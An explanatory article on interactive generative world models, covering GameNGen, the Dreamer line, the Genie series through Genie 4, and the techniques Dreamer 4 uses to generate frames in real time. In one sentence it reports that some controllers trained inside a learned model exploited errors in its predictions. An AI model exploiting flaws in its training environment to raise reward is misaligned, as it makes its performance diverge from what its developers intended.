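# Interactive Generative World Models and the Training of Agents in Imagined Environments

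## What an interactive world model is

An interactive world model is a neural network that generates an environment frame by frame in response to the actions of a person or an AI agent. Researchers build these models partly so that people can explore invented places, and partly so that agents can practise without wearing out a robot or crashing a car. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) presents GameNGen, a network that simulates the computer game DOOM. It replaces the game's hand-written program and generates each frame from the recent frames and key presses, 20 times a second on a single chip. When an agent presses the key for "forward", the next frame shows the corridor from slightly further along. Doors open, ammunition runs down and monsters take damage, although nobody wrote rules for these events into the network.

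### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary for such systems comes from reinforcement learning. The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next. In DOOM, it is the contents of the program's memory, including any monster hidden behind a wall. The *observation* is what the player receives, which in DOOM is the pixels on the screen and shows only part of the state. An *action* in DOOM is a key press. After each action, the environment moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the player receives a new observation. In DOOM, the program logic and any randomness in it determine this probability. Such a system is called a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

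A *reward* is a number that scores a step. In one DOOM scenario, Take Cover, monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, let the number of time steps survived serve as the agent's total reward. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to raise the expected total reward, which Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes as

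$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $\tau$ is one play-through under the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The play-through itself, a sequence of observations and actions, is a *rollout*. (Oh keeps that word for imagined sequences, but Ha and Schmidhuber use it for real ones too.)

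Learning by trial and error requires an environment to act in. *Behaviour cloning* instead trains the policy on recordings of someone playing, to predict which key the player pressed at each frame. It needs neither an environment nor a reward, but the policy inherits the player's habits. *Offline data* is a fixed set of recordings made before training, which the learner does not add to.

GameNGen's training set fits that description. Valevski and colleagues had an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent play DOOM, recorded it from its first random key presses to its more skilled play, and trained the network on 70 million examples from the recordings. A policy trained to imitate all of this play would probably play rather badly. Reinforcement learning would need the outcomes of key presses that the agent never made, which the recordings don't contain. A model trained on the same recordings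 to predict how DOOM responds can estimate those outcomes.

### One frame at a time

In symbols, a world model is a probability distribution over the next observation, given past observations and actions:

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},\,a_{\le t})$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is all frames up to the present one, $a_{\le t}$ is all actions including the one just taken, and $\theta$ is the network's learned weights. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey by Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), adds a further condition $c_t$, such as a text prompt or a reference image. The model gives a distribution rather than a single answer because the same key press can have several outcomes. For example, a monster may step left or right, and the screen does not show in advance which way it will go.

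To run the model, one samples a frame, shows it to the agent, takes the agent's next action, and appends both to the history. This is *autoregressive generation*. A whole rollout then alternates between policy and model, and its probability, from a given first frame, is

$$\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t})\;p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a_{\le t})$$

The expression keeps the same form if the real game replaces $p_\theta$. The policy receives frames and returns key presses in both cases, so it can in principle train in the model and then play the real game.

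A text-to-video generator instead computes $p(o_{1:T}\mid c)$, the probability of an entire clip of $T$ frames given a caption $c$, with no action as an input. The chain rule of probability can split this into frame-by-frame factors, but a typical video diffusion model never computes them. It starts with noise in every frame and denoises all the frames together, so information passes both backwards and forwards in time. By the time a viewer sees frame 10 and wants to turn left, frame 40 has already been generated and has influenced frame 10. To make such a generator interactive, as Liu and colleagues explain, engineers have to remove the dependence on later frames and add the action as an input. Generating the clip faster is not enough, because the whole clip would still be finished before the viewer could act.

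Some models lie in between. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey, gives a formula for the video model of a robot's surroundings that amounts to

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+H}\mid c,\;o_t,\;a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})$$

where $c$ is an instruction in words and $H$ the number of frames that come out at once. Such a model predicts where a given sequence of $H$ movements would lead, and that is enough for comparing plans. But the whole sequence must be ready beforehand, and within those $H$ steps nobody can react to what the camera shows. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, met the same obstacle with MineWorld, a model of the building game Minecraft. Its fast decoding method needs the actions in advance, so they could not include it in their tests with a human player.

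Whether a world model is interactive depends more on when it receives commands than on what form they take. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) describes a world model that accepts free-form written instructions, much like a video generator. It counts as interactive because each instruction arrives during generation and its effects must persist in later frames.

### Engines, 3D scenes and feature predictors

A conventional game engine repeatedly updates the state from the player's input and then renders that state as pixels. Programmers write the rules for both steps. The engine stores the ammunition count as a number in memory, and the number stays there whether or not the screen shows it. The world model's formula has no separate term for the state, only past frames and actions, and a real model can use only a limited number of those. GameNGen works from its last 64 frames, a little over three seconds of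 play. The ammunition count can persist beyond that window because the status bar shows it in every frame, but a monster that the player left in another room a minute ago no longer appears in any of the frames the model uses.

*Programmable World Model* (2026) traces this weakness to training. The usual objective rewards plausible-looking frames but does not require the model to keep a lasting, structured record of what is where. The paper proposes a hybrid in which a lightweight engine keeps and advances the state while a video model only renders it. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) treats such hybrids as a separate family. Hybrids recover the engine's exactness, but the rules for whatever the engine tracks must come from somewhere other than video. GameNGen also relied on an engine for its training data, since the original DOOM produced every frame it learned from.

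A fixed 3D reconstruction has nearly the opposite strengths. A *radiance field* is a function, usually a network, that returns the colour and density at any point of a scene, while *Gaussian splatting* represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. In both cases, software computes the picture from a stored scene and a camera position, so a chair stays in place when the viewer leaves the room and returns. But the viewer can move only the camera. Liu and colleagues give the example of WonderWorld, which builds splat scenes from a single image. A user can move through these scenes, but nothing happens in them.

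An explainer in Mint uses a shop to illustrate the trade-offs between two approaches. A video-based model, such as Google's Project Genie, generates the next aisle only when the user walks into it. Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, generates the whole shop first, so several people can be in it together. The boundary between the approaches is shifting because newer systems such as NeoVerse add moving objects to 3D scenes.

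Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that a world model needs to produce pictures at all. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, turns each observation into a set of abstract features and predicts the next features from the present ones. With actions included, this comes to

$$z_t=e(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=g(z_t,a_t)$$

where $e$ is the encoder and $g$ the predictor. The training does not ask for the pixels back. The argument for this is economy: a person deciding whether to take an umbrella does not picture every second of the day, and a model that must predict each leaf on each tree spends its capacity on detail that no decision depends on. The cost is that there is no world on a screen for a person to explore, or to inspect for mistakes.

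Some researchers use "world model" even more broadly, for any predictive knowledge in a language model's weights. Oh calls such models implicit and distinguishes them from explicit ones. Only explicit models have dynamics that a program can run forward step by step, so only they can be used in place of an environment.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

The idea of a world model is much older than the networks now used to build one. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and test actions on it before taking them. In 1990, according to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a controller an additional module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions, and called it the world model. Richard Sutton's Dyna followed a year later. In Dyna, an agent learns from real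 steps, fits a model to them, and then makes further updates on steps that the model generates. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) classes this as background planning, as distinct from decision-time planning, where the agent searches with the model just before it acts.

Ha and Schmidhuber revived the design in 2018 with newer networks. A vision network compresses each frame into a short numerical code, or *latent*, $z_t$. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary $h_t$ of the past, predicts the next code as $P(z_{t+1}\mid a_t,z_t,h_t)$. A controller then picks the action from $z_t$ and $h_t$ with a linear formula. For a car-racing game, the two networks had about 4.8 million parameters and the controller had 867. Over 100 trials, the controller averaged 632 points when given only $z_t$ and 906 when also given $h_t$, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

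That controller learned on the real track. For Take Cover, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside the recurrent network's predictions and then moved it to the real game. This is the modern form of *imagination training*, though some controllers also learned to exploit errors in the predictions. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), observes that most earlier work had learned a model but still trained the agent in the actual environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with the first success at scale from pixels, but stresses that only the tools were new, since the architecture was 28 years old.

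PlaNet, from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, improved the model itself by splitting its latent state in two:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad s_t\sim p(s_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the model's own latent estimate of the state. The deterministic part $h_t$ retains information from earlier steps, and the random part $s_t$ allows for several possible futures. The experiments indicated that planning needs both. A purely random model has trouble retaining information over many steps, while a purely deterministic model predicts only one future and has inaccuracies that a planner can easily exploit.

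PlaNet chose actions by planning with its model instead of using a policy network. At every step, it sampled many candidate action sequences and added up the rewards that the model predicted for each. It then sampled new sequences around the best ones, and after a few rounds it took one action and planned again. On simulated control tasks, it outscored A3C, a standard method that uses no model, with about 200 times less interaction on average. Like JEPA, it could plan without generating images, but it learned its latents by reconstructing frames during training, which JEPA does not do.

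The Dreamer series kept this kind of latent model but replaced the search with a learned policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method actor-critic learning, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates future reward. *Dream to Explore* (2021) reports that Dreamer 2 reached human-level play on Atari games. Dreamer 3 applied one algorithm to many domains, including Minecraft.

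### Two lines of work

All these models were small, and each learned one environment from that environment's own data. Researchers developed video generators separately. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by their training data and the control they offer. World models trained on video with recorded actions and gave control over every frame, whereas video models trained on video with text and gave control only over the whole clip. The data explain much of the difference in scope, because recorded actions exist mainly where somebody has logged key presses or motor commands, while the internet has video of nearly everything. Genie, the first in a series of Google DeepMind models, learned from video without action labels and still offered frame-by-frame control.

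By 2025 the two lines had complementary faults. In the Dreamer 4 paper, Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 3 as fast and accurate in narrow environments but unable to fit the variety of the real world. They write that controllable video models such as Genie 3, then the newest of its series, covered diverse scenes but struggled with precise object physics and often needed many processors to run one scene. They did not base this second judgement on a direct comparison, because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, too few controls for the Minecraft tests. Dreamer 4 uses the scalable architecture of the video generators, trained with recorded mouse and keyboard actions to be accurate enough for a policy to learn inside it.

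## How generated video became steerable in real time

The first Genie model, from February 2024, produced about one frame a second. It had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), and Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games. It could generate a new platform-game scene from a single picture, and it learned what actions a player might take from the video alone. A person could steer the scene but hardly play in it, because a character's jump could take several seconds to appear and the model used only the last 16 frames, so it soon lost information about anything that scrolled off the screen.

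GameNGen followed in August 2024 and ran in real time, which Genie 1 could not do. But it simulated only DOOM, at low resolution (TechTalks, *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3*, 2025).

That autumn the start-ups Decart and Etched released Oasis, a copy of Minecraft that a network generates frame by frame, and anyone with the Chrome browser could try it. Players soon found that if they looked straight up at the sky or straight down at the ground, they saw a completely different landscape when they looked back, as Willison (2024) reported in *Genie 2*, a blog entry about the model that came next. This fault fits a model that, like GameNGen, works only from recent frames, because a screen full of sky contains almost no information about the hillside where the player is standing.

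### Genie 2: many worlds, at a price in speed

*Genie 2*, which DeepMind announced on 4 December 2024, was not limited to one game or to two dimensions. It turns a single image, which can be a photograph, an artist's sketch or the output of an image generator, into a 3D environment that a person or an agent can explore with keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024). If the image shows a robot in a wood, the model has to identify the robot, without being told, as the thing the arrow keys should move. It also generates doors that open, balloons that burst and barrels that explode when shot. Different key presses from the same first frame lead to different continuations, so an agent can find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

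The developers also published clips of some failures. In one, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing, and in another, a character who should be snowboarding does parkour.

Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, according to Parker-Holder and colleagues, though most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* treats the minute as a theoretical limit, because the model often started to hallucinate much earlier. Unlike Oasis, Genie 2 had some memory of places that had gone out of view. DeepMind didn't say how long this memory lasted, but TechTalks puts it at around 10 seconds.

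All the published clips came from the full model, which was too slow for live play. DeepMind also had a distilled version, a faster network trained to imitate the full one, which ran in real time with some loss of quality. So at the end of 2024, a player could have either a fast model of one game or a model of almost any scene that was slow or visibly worse.

### Genie 3 and Project Genie

Genie 3, announced on 5 August 2025, combined variety and speed. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that generates a world from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames a second, for a few minutes of interaction. Its frames have four times as many pixels as the 360p frames of Genie 2.

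*Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the developers' abstract for a NeurIPS talk, presents Genie 3 as the first "foundation world model" with real-time interaction at that resolution and frame rate. The claim needs these qualifications because GameNGen and Oasis had already run in real time, though each simulated a single game, and so had the distilled Genie 2, at reduced quality.

Genie 3 also had a longer visual memory, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter put at about one minute. When a user returns to a place, the model can draw on how it looked up to a minute earlier. In one recording, the trees beside a Greek temple pass in and out of view over 40 seconds and look the same each time. The model has no explicit 3D representation of the scene, and the developers call its consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that they did not build it in directly.

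They also write that the worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, which is longer than the memory. Both can be true, because a generated forest can still look like the same forest long after the model has lost the position of a particular tree. TechSpot reported from a Google talk at the 2026 Game Developers Conference that the initial Genie 3 release kept a world consistent for only a few seconds, and the current one for around a minute. The one-minute figure matches the stated visual memory. The figure of a few seconds is hard to reconcile with the temple recording and may describe an earlier model.

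Users could now change a world with text as well as create one. With what DeepMind calls promptable world events, a user can type a request during the session to change the weather or add an object or character. The agent does not necessarily carry out these changes itself. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the agent's narrow range of direct actions first among the model's limitations.

For almost six months, only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. Then, on 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie, a web application built around the model, to adults in the United States who subscribe to AI Ultra, a paid Google plan. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) explains how the application works. The user describes a character and a setting, and a separate image generator, Nano Banana Pro, draws a preview that the user can correct before entering the world.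 Genie 3 then generates the path ahead as the user walks, drives or flies. Users can also rework existing worlds by adding to the prompts that produced them.

The product offered less than the research model, with explorations limited to 60 seconds and no promptable events. Rivas and colleagues warn that worlds may not follow the prompt or real physics, and that characters can be slow to respond or hard to control. The time limit had to do with cost, since each session needs dedicated computing power for as long as it runs, and longer sessions would have left room for fewer users.

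In May 2026 Google added real locations from Street View. In heise online's interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie team named robotics and simulating disasters as its main interests, although many people first think of games when they see these worlds.

### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, now the latest version, on 27 October 2026. The model's official page, *Genie 4*, describes worlds that a user can change "live" by asking for different weather, another character or a new camera position. The user can keep navigating with the keyboard while making these changes.

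Genie 3 already had promptable events in 2025, so live editing in Genie 4 was less new than much of the coverage suggested. Genie 4 differs partly in its use of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. According to the DeepMind announcement quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), Gemini adapts each typed prompt to the surrounding scene and continues to monitor and steer the scene between prompts.

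Genie 4 is the first model in the series to generate audio together with the pictures, including wind in trees, waves, footsteps on leaves, music and speech. Its characters can hold a conversation and react to what the user types and to events around them. DeepMind also claims better collisions and aerodynamics, and regards the movement of people as the largest advance. Its evidence for these gains is a set of sample videos.

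Gemini models contribute to the simulation in several ways, and accounts of their roles differ. According to DeepMind's page, Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, while other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) describes a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the new "underlying engine". The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026), instead reports that Flash monitors the generated scene, breaks a goal into steps and checks whether each step has succeeded. Mynavi's account is more specific and fits better with DeepMind's description of Gemini interpreting prompts and making plans.

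DeepMind lists six limitations:

- Visual details and objects can shift or drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around a scene.
- The model has difficulty with complex interactions among users, several independent agents and a shared environment.
- It cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.
- Text in the scene is often legible only if the opening description contained it.
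- Continuous interaction lasts a few minutes at most.
- Real-time audio is not yet accurate enough.

Four of these (other agents, real places, legible text and short duration) were already on the list for Genie 3, in nearly the same words. Drift and audio are new entries. Audio was added because the feature itself is new. Drift was hardly a new problem, but a model that accepts free edits during a session has more chances to drift. DeepMind has removed the old entry on the narrow range of actions an agent can perform directly, but it has not published a list of the actions now available.

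Google has delivered part of the wider access it promised for Genie 4. In October, DeepMind gave the model to a small number of trusted testers and promised it to AI Ultra subscribers and to early-access partners of the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, the services through which outside programmers use Google's models. On 18 November, in *Genie 4 is now available*, Google opened it to eligible Ultra subscribers and started a waiting list for the cheaper AI Pro plan, but did not mention the API partners. API access matters more for research on agents, because a training program has to send its actions to the model automatically, and a person using a browser cannot supply the millions of steps that reinforcement learning often needs.

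Google said in the same announcement that it was still working on camera latency, the delay between a command to turn the view and the turn itself. The delay matters because the model's main selling point is live control.

### How long a generated world lasts

Reports on these systems often conflate three durations. *Session length* is how long the model can keep generating while someone steers. *Visual memory* is how long the model retains the appearance of a place that has left the screen. A *product time limit* is how long the company lets a session run, regardless of whether the model could continue. The table lists them separately for Google's systems.

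| | Genie 1 | GameNGen | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | August 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 pixels in training | 320 × 240 pixels | 360p | 720p | undisclosed |
| Frames per second | about 1 | 20 | undisclosed | 24 | undisclosed |
| Length of session | undisclosed | several minutes | up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | a few minutes | a few minutes; about 1 minute in a later report |
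| Visual memory | 16 frames | 64 frames, about 3 seconds | undisclosed | about 1 minute | undisclosed |
| Time limit in Project Genie | not offered | not offered | not offered | 60 seconds, then 3 minutes from November 2026 | undisclosed |
| Controls | actions learned from video | DOOM's keys | keyboard and mouse | navigation, text events | navigation, live text edits |
| Access | research paper | research paper | none outside DeepMind | selected testers, then Project Genie | trusted testers, then Project Genie |

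Press reports give a figure of two minutes for Genie 4, double that of Genie 3, but they disagree about what it measures. According to The Indian Express, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. According to gen-ai.news, the maximum session length has doubled from one minute to two. Both readings fit a doubling, because Genie 3's visual memory and its original time limit in Project Genie were each one minute. The figure cannot mean that the research model's session length doubled, because Genie 3 could already run for a few minutes.

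Before Genie 4's public release, DeepMind's page offered "a few minutes of continuous interaction". On 19 November, the day after the release, Mynavi News gave a figure of about one minute, citing the official page. DeepMind may have revised the page when subscribers gained access. The shorter figure is at least consistent with Google's advice to use Genie 3 for longer runs, which can now last three minutes per generation. Subscribers therefore have to choose between Genie 4's better pictures and sound and Genie 3's longer sessions. Google has not explained the difference.

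None of this shows how far back Genie 4's visual memory extends, and DeepMind has published no figure for it. Two minutes of memory would be a real advance for an agent that has to return to a place it has already visited, much more so than a two-minute session with the old memory.

### What DeepMind has not disclosed

DeepMind has disclosed less about recent versions of Genie than about early ones. The Genie 1 paper gives the number of parameters, the training data and the architecture. For Genie 2, DeepMind outlined the design. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a latent, and a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next latent from earlier ones and the player's actions. DeepMind described the training data only as "a large video dataset" and did not give the model's size.

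DeepMind has said little publicly about how Genie 3 works beyond that it generates frames one after another and refers back to earlier ones. It has not disclosed the model's size, what videos it was trained on, what hardware runs it or how the network is built. For Genie 4, it has not disclosed these details or even the resolution and frame rate. DeepMind writes that Genie 4 "incorporates and builds on capabilities from the Gemini family", which could mean that the models share weights, that one was trained on the other's output, or that separate models exchange messages while the simulation runs.

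Without access to the architecture and training data, outsiders cannot test the claim that Genie 3's consistency is emergent. That consistency would be much less surprising if the model had a special memory component, or if its training videos were chosen because the camera returns to the same spot. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Genie 3 generates a convincing ski slope because it has learned in general how skiers move or because the scene closely resembles footage in the training set.

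Hafner and colleagues remark that models like Genie 3 need many processors. DeepMind has published nothing that would confirm or refute this for Genie 3. If they are right, training an agent on millions of steps inside such a model could be very expensive.

Genie 4's coherence is also hard to attribute. If Gemini continually corrects the scene, a coherent session may reflect Gemini's supervision more than any improvement in the world model. A researcher who wanted to use the world model alone would need to know how much each contributes. DeepMind's public pages for Genie 3 and Genie 4 do not show this, because they offer sample videos but no benchmark scores.

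Subscribers can check some things themselves, such as how long a session lasts or whether a building is still there when they turn back to it. These tests show how the whole product behaves but don't explain why it behaves that way.

### The rivals in 2026

Runway, a company known for AI video, released its second world model, GWM Worlds 2, some months before Genie 4. The Indian Express reports that it also responds to user input as it runs and generates audio, so Genie 4 was not the first world model with sound, though it was DeepMind's first. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* also lists Happy Oyster, a world model from China's Alibaba, as a competitor, and notes that two minutes, even if the figure is right, is short for a game or a long training run.

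Larger companies have begun to buy specialist firms. The chip maker AMD acquired World Labs, the company behind Marble, for $8.2 billion. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, also reports that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, one of the two firms behind Oasis, and that the car maker Rivian had bought Third Dimension to test self-driving software in simulation.

Unlike the Genie models, Skywork AI's Matrix-Game series and LingBot-World, from Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, have weights that anyone can download. Outside researchers can therefore count the parameters, measure the frame rate on known hardware, and run the same scene a hundred times with different actions.

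## How the next frame is generated fast enough

Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, which gives a world model 41.7 milliseconds to generate each frame. Minecraft runs at 20 frames a second, so a model of it has 50 milliseconds. Dreamer 4 meets the Minecraft limit. It is the best-documented example because Hafner and colleagues describe its whole design and measure what most parts of it contribute to speed and picture quality.

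Dreamer 4 generates a frame with two networks. The *tokenizer*, with 400 million parameters, has an encoder that compresses a frame into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. The dynamics model, with 1.6 billion parameters, predicts the next latent from earlier latents and the player's actions. During play, the encoder only has to process the opening frame, because the dynamics model's predictions then serve as the history.

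### Compressing the frames

Each frame of the Minecraft recordings is 640 by 360 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 691,200 numbers. The tokenizer pads the frame slightly, cuts it into 960 square patches and compresses these into 256 *tokens*, the vectors that a transformer handles as units. Each token has 32 numbers, so the latent has 8,192, about 84 times fewer than the frame.

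Hafner and colleagues train the tokenizer to reproduce each frame from its latent. The loss adds the squared pixel error to LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in the features an image-recognition network extracts from them. They also hide a random share of the patches, up to 90 per cent, so that the encoder must infer them from the rest. They found that this made the layout of generated scenes more consistent. The tokenizer doesn't use later frames, so it can decode each frame as soon as its latent exists.

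The dynamics model is a transformer, in which every token draws on information from other tokens through an operation called *attention*. Dreamer 4 restricts attention so that a token can draw only on its own frame and earlier ones, which means a new frame cannot change the results already computed for older frames. The system can therefore store those results in a *key-value cache* and compute only the new frame.

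### Removing noise step by step

*Diffusion models* generate the next latent by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The noise determines which of the possible frames emerges, and later steps fill in its detail. A model trained to predict the latent in one pass with a squared-error penalty would instead blend the possible outcomes, because their average has the smallest expected error. If a monster were equally likely to step left or right, the model would predict a faint monster on both sides.

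Dreamer 4 uses a simple variant called *flow matching*. Let $x$ be a clean latent from the recordings, $\varepsilon$ random noise of the same size, and $u$ the signal level, a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two in a straight line,

$$x_u=(1-u)\,\varepsilon+u\,x$$

so that $u=0$ is pure noise and $u=1$ is the clean latent. The network $f_\theta$ receives the mixture and has to predict the velocity, which is the direction from the noise to the clean latent:

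$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\left\|f_\theta(x_u,u)-(x-\varepsilon)\right\|^2$$

To generate a latent, the system starts with noise and repeatedly moves a distance $d$ in the predicted direction:

$$x_{u+d}=x_u+d\,f_\theta(x_u,u)$$

Each of these steps is one pass through the network. A single step with $d=1$ would cover the whole distance, but it would produce the faint double monster again, because pure noise contains no information about $x$ and the best velocity the network can predict there points to the average of all possible frames. After a small step, the mixture is slightly closer to one outcome, and the network can use that in its next prediction. Typical diffusion models therefore take 64 steps or more.

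If 64 passes had to fit into 41.7 milliseconds, each could take only 0.65 milliseconds. Hafner and colleagues' starting design, with 64 steps, generated 0.8 frames a second on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, or 1.25 seconds per frame, which is 30 times the limit. With 4 steps, the same network reached 9.1 frames a second, or 110 milliseconds per frame. The two speeds imply that each pass took roughly 19 milliseconds and that every frame took about another 30 milliseconds regardless of the number of passes. At that rate even two passes would take too long, so the passes had to be faster as well as fewer.

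### A separate noise level for each frame

An ordinary video diffusion model gives all frames of a clip the same noise level, but a frame-by-frame model has to denoise one frame when the earlier ones are already finished. *Diffusion forcing* trains the model for this by drawing a separate signal level $u_t$ for every frame $t$ in a training clip. One frame may be almost clean, the next pure noise, and the one after that half signal and half noise. The network learns to denoise every frame, using the frames before it as history. The combinations it trains on include the one that occurs during play, in which finished frames are followed by a frame of pure noise.

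The network also gets used to flawed histories, and during play its history consists of its own slightly flawed output. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past latents during play as well, to make the model less sensitive to small errors in them. (They give the signal level as 0.1, which by their own definition would be nearly pure noise. They presumably mean 10 per cent noise.)

*Causal Forcing* (2026) argues that diffusion forcing is suboptimal for training frame-by-frame generators. In the older alternative, *teacher forcing*, the history during training always consists of clean, real frames. The paper also reports no significant improvement over teacher forcing from three recent alternatives. Its criticism excludes models that denoise a whole continuation at once from a clean opening, because their training matches their use. The objection is probably weaker for Dreamer 4,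 which runs on slightly noisy histories, but Hafner and colleagues' ablation doesn't test this because it includes no model trained with teacher forcing.

### Learning to take large steps

A *shortcut model* receives the step size $d$ as an additional input and learns where a step of that size should end. For the smallest step, it trains with the flow-matching loss above. For every larger step, the network's own predictions supply the target. It takes two steps of half the size,

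$$b'=f_\theta\!\left(x_u,u,\tfrac d2\right),\qquad b''=f_\theta\!\left(x_u+\tfrac d2\,b',\;u+\tfrac d2,\;\tfrac d2\right)$$

and the prediction for the full step should equal their average, $(b'+b'')/2$. If the smallest step is 1/64, the model learns steps of 1/32 from pairs of these, then steps of 1/16 from pairs of 1/32, and after six doublings it can cross from noise to a clean latent at once. All step sizes train together in one phase.

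Large steps fail with the flow-matching loss alone because many training examples could have produced the same noisy input, each with a different target, and the network learns the average of those targets. Shortcut training gives each noisy input a single target for the large step, which is the result of taking small steps from that input. The network can therefore learn to produce, in one large step, the monster on the left from one sample of noise and on the right from another.

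Dreamer 4 combines the two methods in *shortcut forcing*, which gives each frame in a clip its own signal level and step size. During play, the model generates each frame in four steps of size 1/4.

Hafner and colleagues changed one more thing. Their network predicts the clean latent $\hat x$ in place of the velocity, and a line of algebra converts one into the other:

$$\hat v=\frac{\hat x-x_u}{1-u}$$

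A velocity is the clean latent minus the noise, so a network that predicts velocities has to predict the noise as well as the picture. Any noise it fails to cancel in the last step stays in the frame. When the network predicts $\hat x$ instead, the last step ends exactly at $\hat x$, the network's estimate of the clean latent. A little leftover noise hardly matters in a single image, but a world model generates each frame from earlier ones, so the errors can build up into drift over hundreds of frames.

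This is Hafner and colleagues' hypothesis, and their measurements support it only in part. Their quality measure is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real clips, with lower values meaning a closer match. Changing the network's output from velocity to clean latent lowered the FVD only from 329 to 326. The large improvement, to 151, came when they also measured the error on the clean latent. The two errors are related by

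$$\|\hat x-x\|^2=(1-u)^2\,\|\hat v-v\|^2$$

where $v$ is the true velocity. For a network that already predicts $\hat x$, then, the second change mainly alters how much each noise level counts in training. At a signal level of 0.9, the old loss multiplied the squared error in the latent by 100. A velocity-predicting network with the new weighting would have shown whether the output or the weighting matters more, but their ablation contains no such run. In the complete design, velocity prediction with velocity losses gave an FVD of 124, against 57 for the version they adopted.

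### What each change to Dreamer 4 contributed

For the full comparison, Hafner and colleagues trained each version for 48 hours and then generated 1,024 videos of 384 frames, about 19 seconds each, with a fixed policy choosing the actions. They cut these into 16-frame pieces to compute the FVD. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Seconds per training step | Frames per second | FVD |
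|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion forcing, 64 steps for each frame | 9.8 | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps for each frame | 9.8 | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut objective | 9.8 | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network predicts the clean latent | 9.8 | 9.1 | 326 |
| Loss measured on the clean latent | 9.8 | 9.1 | 151 |
| More weight on nearly clean inputs | 9.8 | 9.1 | 102 |
| Alternating short and long training clips | 1.5 | 9.1 | 80 |
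| Attention to past frames in every fourth layer only | 0.6 | 18.9 | 70 |
| Shared keys and values | 0.5 | 23.2 | 71 |
| Attention to the past at the same position only | 0.4 | 30.1 | 91 |
| Register tokens | 0.5 | 28.9 | 91 |
| 128 tokens for each frame, up from 64 | 0.8 | 25.7 | 66 |
| 256 tokens for each frame | 1.7 | 21.4 | 57 |

Generating a frame in 4 steps with a network trained for small steps ruined the picture. The shortcut objective restored nearly all of the quality without slowing generation. The next three changes alter what the network predicts and how training measures and weights its errors, without affecting speed. The last, a weight of $0.9u+0.1$, makes nearly clean inputs count up to ten times as much as pure noise, from which the network can learn little beyond the average frame.

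Dreamer 4's architecture saves computation first by restricting attention. With 256 tokens per frame and a context of 192 frames, full attention would have each new token attend to 49,152 tokens. In Dreamer 4, three out of four layers attend only within the current frame, which doubled the speed. In the remaining layers, each token attends only to tokens at the same position in earlier frames, which reduces the number from 49,152 to 192. This increased the speed again but worsened the FVD from 71 to 91, probably because objects in a moving scene rarely stay in the same position.

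Attention runs in several parallel *heads*. Normally each head keeps its own keys and values in a cache, which the processor has to read again on every pass. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache and reduces memory traffic. This raised the speed from 18.9 to 23.2 frames a second with almost no change in quality.

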